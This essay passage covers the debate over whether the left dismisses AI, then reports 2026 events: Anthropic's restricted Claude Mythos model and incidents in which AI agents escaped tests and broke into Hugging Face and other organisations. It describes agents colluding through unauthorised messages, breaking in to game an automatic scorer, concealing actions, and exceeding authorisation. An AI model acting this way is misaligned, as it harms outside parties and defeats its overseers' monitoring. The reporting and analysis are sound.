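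In her January reply, Bender complained that Rosenberg argued with "pundits" and "influencers" he never named. She also objected that the label portrays critics as frightened, ill-informed or engaged in wishful thinking. She had an unlikely ally in the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Its news site ran a Mind Matters piece, *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), which objects that calling an opponent a denialist removes the need to deal with the opponent's views.

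These objections to the grief theory are fair. Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false, just as the companies' motives for their warnings don't show that the warnings are false. The theory also fits the public mood badly, since Americans generally tell pollsters that AI worries them, and people in denial about a threat would be unlikely to say that. But Rosenberg's separate claim that AI was still improving quickly was correct.

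### What Kagan-Kans accused the left of

In February, Kagan-Kans made a similar complaint in the AI newsletter Transformer, this time about the left. He opened by quoting Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Kagan-Kans argued that left-wing writers had adopted the idea that an LLM is autocomplete and assumed this settled what AI can do. They then couldn't explain why so much money and attention was going into AI, so they called it a con. On that view, nobody needs to regulate AI or prepare for it, because the bubble will burst by itself.

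His best evidence is an article in *N+1* from autumn 2025, which predicted that the bubble would burst and that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, and test scores kept rising through 2026. The bubble may still burst, but the forecast about the technology was wrong, and readers who relied on it had no reason to plan for better AI.

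Kagan-Kans is less convincing when he accuses the left of contradicting itself about jobs. Doctorow expects bosses to fire productive workers and replace them with "janky AI". Bender and Hanna write that AI won't replace your job but will make it much worse. Kagan-Kans calls this picture "practically Cubist", since managers are supposedly filling jobs with something that can't do them. But a company can replace people with a machine that does the work badly if the machine is cheap enough. Automated phone menus are a familiar example. The organiser Kelly Hayes makes this the theme of an interview with Brian Merchant, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world".

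Kagan-Kans chose both the four left-wing passages and the conservative examples himself, so the contrast between them proves little. One of the conservative examples is from a writer in *Commentary* who expects people to get used to the idea that AI models "think". To show that left-wing magazines dismiss AI more often than right-wing ones, a researcher could collect every article on AI from a fixed list of both over the same months. Readers who didn't know where each article came from would judge whether it denied that AI was capable. Kagan-Kans did nothing like this, and he exempts the *New Yorker*, *New York* magazine and the *New York Times*, which many more people read than *N+1*.

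### Replies from Merchant, Jackson and Bracy

In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Merchant answered that Americans were already more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, largely because of arguments from the left. Unions had raised concerns about the threat to jobs, environmental groups about data centres' energy use, and artists about the use of their work without consent. Laws to rein in AI had found majority support in states where legislators had proposed them, such as New York, Colorado and California. Merchant wondered whether people who accused the left of ignorance wanted to change the terms of the debate.

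He admitted that the left couldn't take all the credit, because AI executives had frightened people without its help. Opposition to data centres also extends beyond the left. Fortune (2026) reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer.

Merchant and Kagan-Kans disagree less than their titles suggest. Kagan-Kans thinks left-of-centre politicians are doing better than the intellectuals, and Merchant's examples come mostly from outside the magazines. They also measure success differently, Merchant by laws and public opinion and Kagan-Kans by whether people know what AI can do. Campaigners can win laws and public support without knowing what AI can do. The screenwriters' union dismissed AI as uncreative in 2023, but a few months later it still won a contract under which studios can't require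 writers to use AI.

Gita Jackson, a co-owner of the website Aftermath, was ruder about Kagan-Kans's essay. In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, published there, Jackson points out that leftists adore high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask who benefits from any technology. Jackson recalls that Silicon Valley once promised less work and more leisure, and that companies such as Uber and Lyft then made people work harder. After a decade as a writer in a shrinking industry, Jackson has little reason to expect better from AI.

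Jackson's arguments about the technology are weaker. Jackson argues that a simple calculation stays simple however many billions of times a computer repeats it, and that generative AI often miscounts the Rs in "strawberry". An LLM receives text in pieces that usually cover several letters, which makes counting letters oddly hard, and a model that gets this wrong may still write working software. But Aftermath readers could fairly conclude that Kagan-Kans had given no evidence for his claim that training forces a model to build representations of the world, although Anthropic's researchers had published some in 2025 and published more in July 2026.

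Jackson also writes that AI has improved life for nobody except those who stand to get rich from it. The journalist Jesse Singal is a counterexample, since he pays $20 a month for Claude, which he uses as a research assistant and calls a "pretty good editor". He argues in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques* that whether Claude really "reads" his drafts is an interesting question for philosophers but makes no difference to someone with a deadline. That is a good answer to the claim that AI is useless, but it doesn't support his further claim that AI will obviously "eat a lot of jobs", which he thinks nobody needs a labour economist to confirm. He also criticises Bender and Hanna based on a podcast interview and admits he hasn't read their book.

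Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaigns for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans over Merchant. She says anyone in her line of work has to admit how widespread the dismissive view is. She thinks the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while people worry about their children, their relationships and what makes a human life worthwhile. Conservatives do talk about those worries, she says, and the best case she had heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. She argues that the left can't tell a story about what AI means for people if it has already said that AI doesn't matter.

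Bracy thinks it makes no political difference whether AI is about to match human abilities, because it is already changing society. That is true of some laws, such as a limit on software that fires workers, which is useful no matter how capable the software is. But the case for a law that would stop companies from training more powerful models depends on what those models could do.

### Why people on the left might dismiss AI

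Kagan-Kans and others suggest several causes, based mostly on what individuals told them or posted online. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Transformer that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately moved from universities to companies, which have the computing power they need. The academics who remain are therefore more sceptical on average, and these are the academics the left listens to.

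Many AI researchers have moved to industry. Stanford's AI Index found that about 71% of new American and Canadian PhDs in AI took jobs there in 2022, compared with 41% in 2011. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, considers the market highly concentrated and names Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as its main companies, so researchers who want to train the largest models have few places to go. But this doesn't show that optimists are more likely to leave universities. High salaries attract sceptics too, and people may become optimistic only after they join a company and own shares in it. Bengio stayed at a university and is alarmed by AI's progress, while LeCun was working for Meta when he ranked AI's intelligence below a cat's. Comparing the same researchers' forecasts from before and after they moved would be a better test.

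In a comment under Kagan-Kans's essay, a reader who claims to be a historian gives a different account of universities. According to this reader, humanities scholars mainly worry that students use AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. Some do claim that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but the reader thinks they say so to cope with a tool that has made the college essay useless as a test. If so, they dismiss AI because they have seen how well it works.

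Another proposed explanation is slow peer review. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Kagan-Kans that academics who follow their own publishing rules can't take part in the conversation, because their findings are out of date by the time a journal prints them. The delay is real. For example, Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments on extinction headlines in 2024 and published them in 2025. However, computer scientists usually post papers online before peer review. Apple's researchers did this with their puzzle study, and a reply appeared within days. Slow review also doesn't explain the parrot argument well. Bender and Koller argued that training on text alone can't, in principle, teach meaning, so a better model would give them no reason to change their minds.

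Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't share the autocomplete view, blames cryptocurrency. Technology companies spent the decade before LLMs promoting something he considers useless for production, so people stopped believing them. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, adds Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and a list of disasters that never came, such as the Y2K computer bug and "grey goo" made of tiny machines. (Y2K is a doubtful example, because programmers spent years fixing the faulty software.)

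People have good reason to distrust a salesman with this record, and they should demand proof. But proof is easier to get for AI than it was for the metaverse, since anyone can give a chatbot a task and check the result. Phillips makes a similar point with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers wrongly concluded from his false alarms that there were no wolves.

AI executives also damage their own credibility by building what they warn about. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that people new to the subject conclude that the executives are either "complete psychopaths" or don't believe what they say. Even Hashim, who takes the danger seriously, argues in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that the policies Anthropic's chief executive proposes are so timid that he is easy to dismiss as another executive trying to shape regulation in his favour. Of the proposed causes, this one has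 the clearest support in sceptics' own statements. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the British socialist Richard Seymour called the danger "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" that the industry had played for more than a decade.

Coxon had insisted that it was "not a marketing stunt". Someone who gives up a job to issue a warning is easier to believe than someone who issues it while raising money, though he can be sincere and still be mistaken. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked how AI would kill everyone. This was a better question than Seymour's because answering it requires an argument, which people who expect extinction should be able to give.

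Bluesky, a social network popular with the left, may make matters worse by driving away people who find AI impressive, so that those who stay hear about its strengths less often. In May 2025 Ethan Mollick, the business professor who wants critics to test AI, announced that he would post less there because talking about AI was "really fraught". According to Kagan-Kans, a fairly well-known left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could chase him off the earth too. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that users also hated the announcement by the company that runs Bluesky of Attie, an AI app for building personal feeds. But these are anecdotes about one website, and Seymour and Robinson were writing on X. People can also be hostile to AI without doubting its abilities. An illustrator, for example, may loathe AI because it works well enough to take her clients.

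Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suspects that the real reason the left dismisses AI is that it dislikes the industry's owners. In his theory, many on the left see technology executives as shallow people who got rich by theft, a view they would have to give up if AI could go beyond its "stolen" training data. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle*, suspects that "cultural leftists" sneer at AI's spelling mistakes because they fear for their jobs.

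Neither offers evidence of what these people are thinking, and their theories are hard to test. Disliking the owners isn't enough to make someone dismiss the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of their fiercest critics among American politicians, calls them "AI oligarchs" but considers AI the most sweeping technological change in history. Jackson also expresses dislike of the owners openly, in the title of the Aftermath essay, rather than hiding it behind a theory of language.

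### How far AI denial resembles climate denial

Kagan-Kans compares the left's view of AI with the right's view of global warming. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, but it absorbs infrared radiation, which nitrogen and oxygen let through. People who deny that humans are warming the planet sometimes cite the small percentage to suggest that the gas can't matter. People who dismiss AI because "it only predicts the next word" make the same kind of argument. Both groups infer from a true but unimpressive-sounding description that the effects must be small, without working out what the effects are.

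The comparison is weaker on expert agreement. Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee, writing about public health in 2009, defined denialism as the use of rhetoric to make a question look open when there is a scientific consensus on it. Climate scientists have such a consensus. Scientists have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat since the 19th century, and the United Nations' climate panel calls it unequivocal that people have warmed the planet. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about where their technology is going. Bengio thinks people could lose control of it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to take decades to adopt it. Researchers also have no equivalent of the physics of carbon dioxide from which to calculate what the next model will be able to do.

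AI companies also have a commercial interest in their claims that their products are extremely powerful, and much of the evidence comes from their own laboratories, so people who distrust the industry have a reason to doubt the evidence. In the climate debate, distrust of industry was a reason to listen to the scientists, because oil companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on global warming.

Findings about AI also go out of date much faster. Kagan-Kans concedes that the autocomplete view was perhaps defensible in 2023. A person who tried a chatbot that year, found it useless and never went back would be badly informed in 2026, but wouldn't have rejected any evidence.

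"Denial" is therefore a fair word for rejecting what outsiders can easily check, such as that LLMs write working programs, but not for doubting a forecast. Rosenberg predicts that many of the faces we encounter will soon be masks worn by AI agents, and that failing to accept this will leave us unprepared. He may be right, but people who doubt him aren't denying anything that has already happened.

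### Refusing the industry's terms

Bender rejects the idea that critics have to accept the industry's picture of AI before they can take part in the debate. She objects to the word "denialism" because it turns every discussion into one about whether AI is real, when she wants to discuss who bears its burdens. In her view, people take part when they organise against data centres, bargain over the use of AI at work, or decide not to use it, and so do teachers who show students how companies market chatbots. She grants that the companies' money buys policymakers' attention, but says some policymakers listen to people who can't pay.

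This is a good answer to the claim that critics have left the conversation, because a boycott, for instance, is a political act. Still, people who refuse to find out what AI can do will have trouble writing rules about its capabilities. They can demand payment for artists, but they won't know whether hospitals should worry about AI agents that break into computers.

Progressives who have to win elections find it harder to refuse AI. Kagan-Kans cites American Association of Political Consultants figures showing that 44% of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. Dean Jackson (2026) reports on a conference of progressive activists in Philadelphia that June in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*. In one workshop, about half of those present said they used AI regularly, and about as many said it caused more problems than it solved.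 When a panellist asked which tasks AI should never handle, somebody shouted "everything". Protesters interrupted a display of new AI tools with signs that read "AI don't vote".

Some participants wanted progressives to use small open-source models that they could run themselves on renewable power. At an earlier conference in Atlanta, others had argued that no version of AI could be acceptable. These people disagree about how companies make AI and who controls it. The consultants' figures don't measure how many of those who avoid AI think it doesn't work.

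The Marxist writer Freddie deBoer made a left-wing case for waiting, arguing that a big change won't need anyone to shout "pay attention" when it arrives. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* replies that the change may come suddenly rather than gradually, so it would be wise to think about it beforehand. The columnist complains that left-wing alternatives are so far mostly signals, with little agenda. DeBoer's advice is sensible if change comes slowly enough for people to respond, but risky otherwise.

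### People who don't fit the pattern

By September 2026 the most drastic proposal in Congress came from the left. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules. Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI* describes a discussion in which all three treated AI as a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Klein, the author of *The Shock Doctrine*, said the companies want to be "free from their workers". She dislikes the companies' owners as much as Bender and Hanna do, but she expects AI to eliminate jobs, while they expect it to make jobs worse.

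Phillips accepts that AI companies exaggerate but still thinks the left should worry. He points to people who warn about AI without selling it, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is concerned about the computer systems that banks depend on. Phillips notes that a reader can take that warning seriously without finding human extinction especially plausible.

In 2023, Merchant argued that fear of AI helped companies to sell it. After Coxon's resignation, he still held that AI won't exterminate humanity, but wrote in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) that the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. The next day, in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (Merchant, 2026), he asked Klein and the filmmaker Astra Taylor a question that critics can raise without believing in the danger themselves: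 if the companies believe there is even a small chance of killing everyone, why are they still building it?

Fear of AI has also produced alliances that some on the left won't accept. Bracy had attended a conference in New Orleans run by the Future of Life Institute, whose organisers said the guests ranged from "Bernie to Bannon". The guests included religious leaders and parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, and together they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration. In September, Sanders and two union leaders shared a platform with Bannon at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of joining hands with "the fascist right".

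The right was no more united. Kagan-Kans had written in February that nearly the whole conservative movement agreed AI was not a fake technology. Even if so, conservatives can accept that AI is capable and still dismiss the danger. Andrew Day's *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in The American Conservative in September, describes a growing right-wing consensus that "AI doomerism" is "dumb if not dastardly". Day disagrees with that consensus, and with his magazine's executive director, because he thinks AI agents have already acted unreliably. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, found the same division at a Texas policy forum that month. There the writer Joe Allen adapted his warning to a hard-right audience by calling a data centre an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants".

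## Claude Mythos and the agent break-ins of 2026: danger claims checked by outsiders

People who distrust warnings about AI often bring up GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers found this sensible and others called it a stunt. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

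OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company would release the full model within a few months unless malicious use or a partner's findings changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had already released larger models. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding the full model had probably protected hardly anyone.

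OpenAI also wrote that misuse would become more likely as such models wrote more reliably and coherently. Later, better models produced the stories that flooded *Clarkesworld* in 2023, which were much the sort of junk OpenAI had worried about. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but closer to right about its successors. Sceptics could still reasonably ask for better evidence the next time a company called a model too dangerous to release.

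### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic had more to show when it did this in April 2026. On the 7th it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into software) to release publicly. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* sets out the terms. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, could use Mythos for defence, as could more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It planned to test safeguards on a weaker model first, then release Mythos-class models widely.

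Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that an automatic testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced a working attack 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

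These were the company's figures for a model that few outsiders could use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, gave some independent evidence of a wider change. He said that AI-written security reports had been obvious "slop" until something happened and "the world switched", but he was talking about AI tools in general, not Mythos. Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be justified.

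### Who called it a stunt, and why

A day after the announcement, Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown* that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by switching off sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of the computer. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was better than other recent models, but not dramatically so. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played", he wrote. He still accepted the demonstration as proof that regulators and engineers needed to get their house in order.

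In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport focused on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He thought this looked like "solid incremental progress" rather than a nightmarish leap. The gain looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The Firefox result looks much more like a leap, but it came from one test that Anthropic chose. Newport was right that models had been finding vulnerabilities for years.

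Others focused on Anthropic's motive. Rod Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, compared the phrase "too dangerous to release" to catnip for technology journalists. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended reading everything a company publishes with a new model as advertising, while granting that some of it may be true.

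A forum post called *The Myth about Mythos* suggests that Mythos was slightly better than the old model but used far more computing power, so Anthropic had to ration it and presented the shortage as a safety measure. This is possible, and Anthropic's later price for partners, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, does suggest an expensive model. But the theory doesn't explain the bugs, and Anthropic could have been both short of chips and worried about hackers.

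In May, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's 16-hour horizon for an early Mythos covers only software and only a 50% chance of success. He said nothing about the restriction having been a stunt. He thought much of the gain probably came from tools attached to the model, such as programs that run and check code. He called the assumption that the trend would continue the trillion-pound baby fallacy, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doing so until college. He concluded that there was "no need (yet?) to panic".

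Marcus was harsher in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first widespread release of a model of this class. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had both put their names to the GPT-2 announcement before co-founding Anthropic. He accused them of repeating the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the scare.

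The release is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Anthropic had said in April that it would release the model widely once it had safeguards in place, and a temporary restriction makes sense if defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic also kept a version called Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Somebody other than Anthropic had to test the model to find out whether the danger had been real.

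### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos within days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the results. The first tests were puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

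AISI then tested Mythos on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It couldn't complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment.

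The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences. Journalists presented these findings in opposite ways. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with Mythos finishing the simulation, while Tom Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the question was still open.

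In May the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three. With so few attempts, some of the improvement on "The Last Ones" from three to six could be luck.

Marcus's complaint that a 50% success rate is a low bar applies poorly to an intruder, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance. AISI's caveat about missing defenders is important because real defenders might notice the first failure and lock the intruder out.

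AISI's tests supported the central claim, that Mythos could carry out attacks earlier models couldn't, and Willison (2026) read them the same way. The tests didn't support the columnist Thomas Friedman's fear, expressed in the New York Times, that children might soon blow up the power grid by accident. Security experts interviewed for Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* agreed that the capability mattered, but not all of them believed the most alarming claims.

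### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all these tests, people had told the model to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing them in a closed environment on ExploitGym, a set of security problems, some of which may be impossible to solve, and the agents got out. Two models were involved, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators writing for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

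*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a timeline of the attack. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between the 11th and the 13th. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on the 16th. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An alert on the 19th led OpenAI's staff to look at their own agents, and on the 21st the company admitted responsibility.

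The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at a third service, and had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction on 29 July. *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the main figures, though the blog post opens with a joke about how hard it is to take the industry seriously. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the first on 9 July and the last on 13 July. These dates come from Hugging Face's records and match OpenAI's, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to help fake an attack on itself.

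A further check came in August from two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. They found that around 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers to their test and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers. Early press reports had assumed that the agents were looking for the answers themselves.

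The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI had asked for the inquiry, supplied the data and agreed its limits. METR (2026) thanks the company for sharing fuller records after the investigators complained of gaps. The agreed scope excluded the break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the months before July. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI's own report leaves out its researchers' instructions to the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had strayed from them.

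### Other companies and other victims

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In early August Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test.

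Governments and police forces have since spoken about other cases. Qubit's *Félelem vagy elszámoltatás* (2026), an explainer from a Hungarian news site, reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in late September that OpenAI had broken into one of the country's health databases. In October press reports collected in Science and Culture's *Legal Liability for the AI Geniuses?* (2026), Philadelphia's police said that during an internal test, an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

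Two other October stories involved AI agents outside a laboratory's tests. American banks found unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts, some apparently taking actions the customers hadn't asked for. A defence contractor's employee let a personal Claude agent run on a Pentagon network for two months before anyone noticed. A person made the first mistake in the Pentagon case, and the report from the banks doesn't establish how the agents got in.

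### Publicity, negligence or danger

Some commentators saw the summer's incidents as publicity for companies about to hold an IPO, their first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta,* (Bordoloi 2026) jokingly called the incidents entertainment for AI's "IPO season". *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain 2026) reported on an investigation that accused OpenAI and Anthropic of hyping such scares while arguing for rules that only the largest companies could afford.

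Others blamed careless people. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argued that the word "rogue" makes an agent sound like a person with a will, which suits headlines and hides the real problems. A third group thought the incidents showed that AI was dangerous. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of the *Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Another writer in the same magazine had compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's.

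Each conclusion leads one to expect different facts:

| Reading | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Publicity | The company announces the incident first, at a convenient time, and outsiders can't confirm it |
| Negligence | Staff miss warnings, detect the problem late and tell the victims later still |
| Danger | Different companies' agents do similar things without orders, and cause real harm |

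The record counts against the idea that OpenAI staged the attack. Hugging Face announced it first, and OpenAI would have had to fake its query about its own data. The incident also drew a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Willison (2026) linked to an article whose title described the incident as either the first known runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". As marketing, it would have shown customers that OpenAI couldn't keep track of its own product.

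A weaker version could still be true, in which the company didn't plan the incident but used it afterwards. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff showed some of the eerier messages the agents had sent each other, and the company then left them out of its written report. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above the offer price when they began trading on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't put investors off. But Anthropic's sales were growing fast enough to explain their interest, so we can't tell from the price whether fear added to it.

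The evidence of negligence is strong, and most of it comes from OpenAI. A team there had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board in May, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around tools that didn't work. This supports Techdirt's objection to the word "rogue", because developers had reinforced some of the behaviour that later surprised them.

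Delays in notifying those affected continued into the autumn, when Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. In October, Sam Altman complained that the targets of attacks "have acted too slowly". Organisations should fix their software faster, but Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from one of its customers.

People often blame negligence rather than dangerous AI. Alan Woodward, a security professor at the University of Surrey, says that responsibility lies with people and AI is a tool, so it's people we need to control. He is right about responsibility, but negligence matters this much only when the unattended system can do harm. ELIZA could have run unwatched for years without breaking into anybody's servers. Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and two other companies reported break-ins of their own within weeks. In *The Hugging Face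 hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that such an incident had been predictable and exposed a blind spot in policy.

The facts therefore support claims of both negligence and danger, though not everything that people mean by danger. The agents were trying to get a passing score, had far more computing time than customers can buy, and attacked a company designed to run a lot of strangers' code. That gives an intruder many openings, according to a commentator Willison quotes. The agents also concealed some of their actions, which ought to worry anyone who relies on monitoring. But no investigator has reported that they meant to hurt people or escape permanently.

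### Whether a pause is a costly signal

After the attack, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. An expensive pause might be better evidence than words alone that a company believes its own warnings. Economists call an action a costly signal when it would be too expensive for someone insincere to imitate.

Suppose that a pause costs a company *C* in lost time and sales and earns it *B* in goodwill. If the danger is real, the pause also spares the company an expected loss *L*. A company that sees no danger will pause only if *B* > *C*. A company that does see danger will pause if *B* + *L* > *C*. A pause is informative when the cost lies between the two:

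*B* < *C* < *B* + *L*

If *C* is less than *B*, both kinds of company pause, and we learn nothing from the pause. Holding back Mythos may have been an example. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales but gained enormous attention, and if it was short of chips, it couldn't have made all of those sales anyway.

The companies also gave up fairly little in the August pauses. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra, but began releasing it on 3 September. It kept selling its existing products throughout. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training too.

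OpenAI's next pause had no end date. On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident of its safeguards, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. The pause would be expensive if it lasted, but OpenAI stayed in the news by publishing its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than two weeks later.

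Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most expensive decision on the list. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Reuters report of 28 September that cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI was then trying to raise at least $30 billion, and a new model would have helped. The news also came from a newspaper rather than a launch event.

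Even so, an expensive pause shows only that OpenAI expects some kind of loss. After its agents had broken into another business, the company faced lawsuits, subpoenas and nervous customers. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and a company might keep it off the market without being worried about human extinction. These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI considers another accident likely and costly, but only weak evidence of what its leaders believe will happen to humanity.

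Outsiders also have to take the pauses on trust, because they can't see what the company's computers are doing. Amodei addressed this in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. A company risks little by calling on everyone to slow down, since it keeps its place if its rivals slow down and has promised nothing if they don't. That may be why OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk all supported the call within hours, as Qubit reports.

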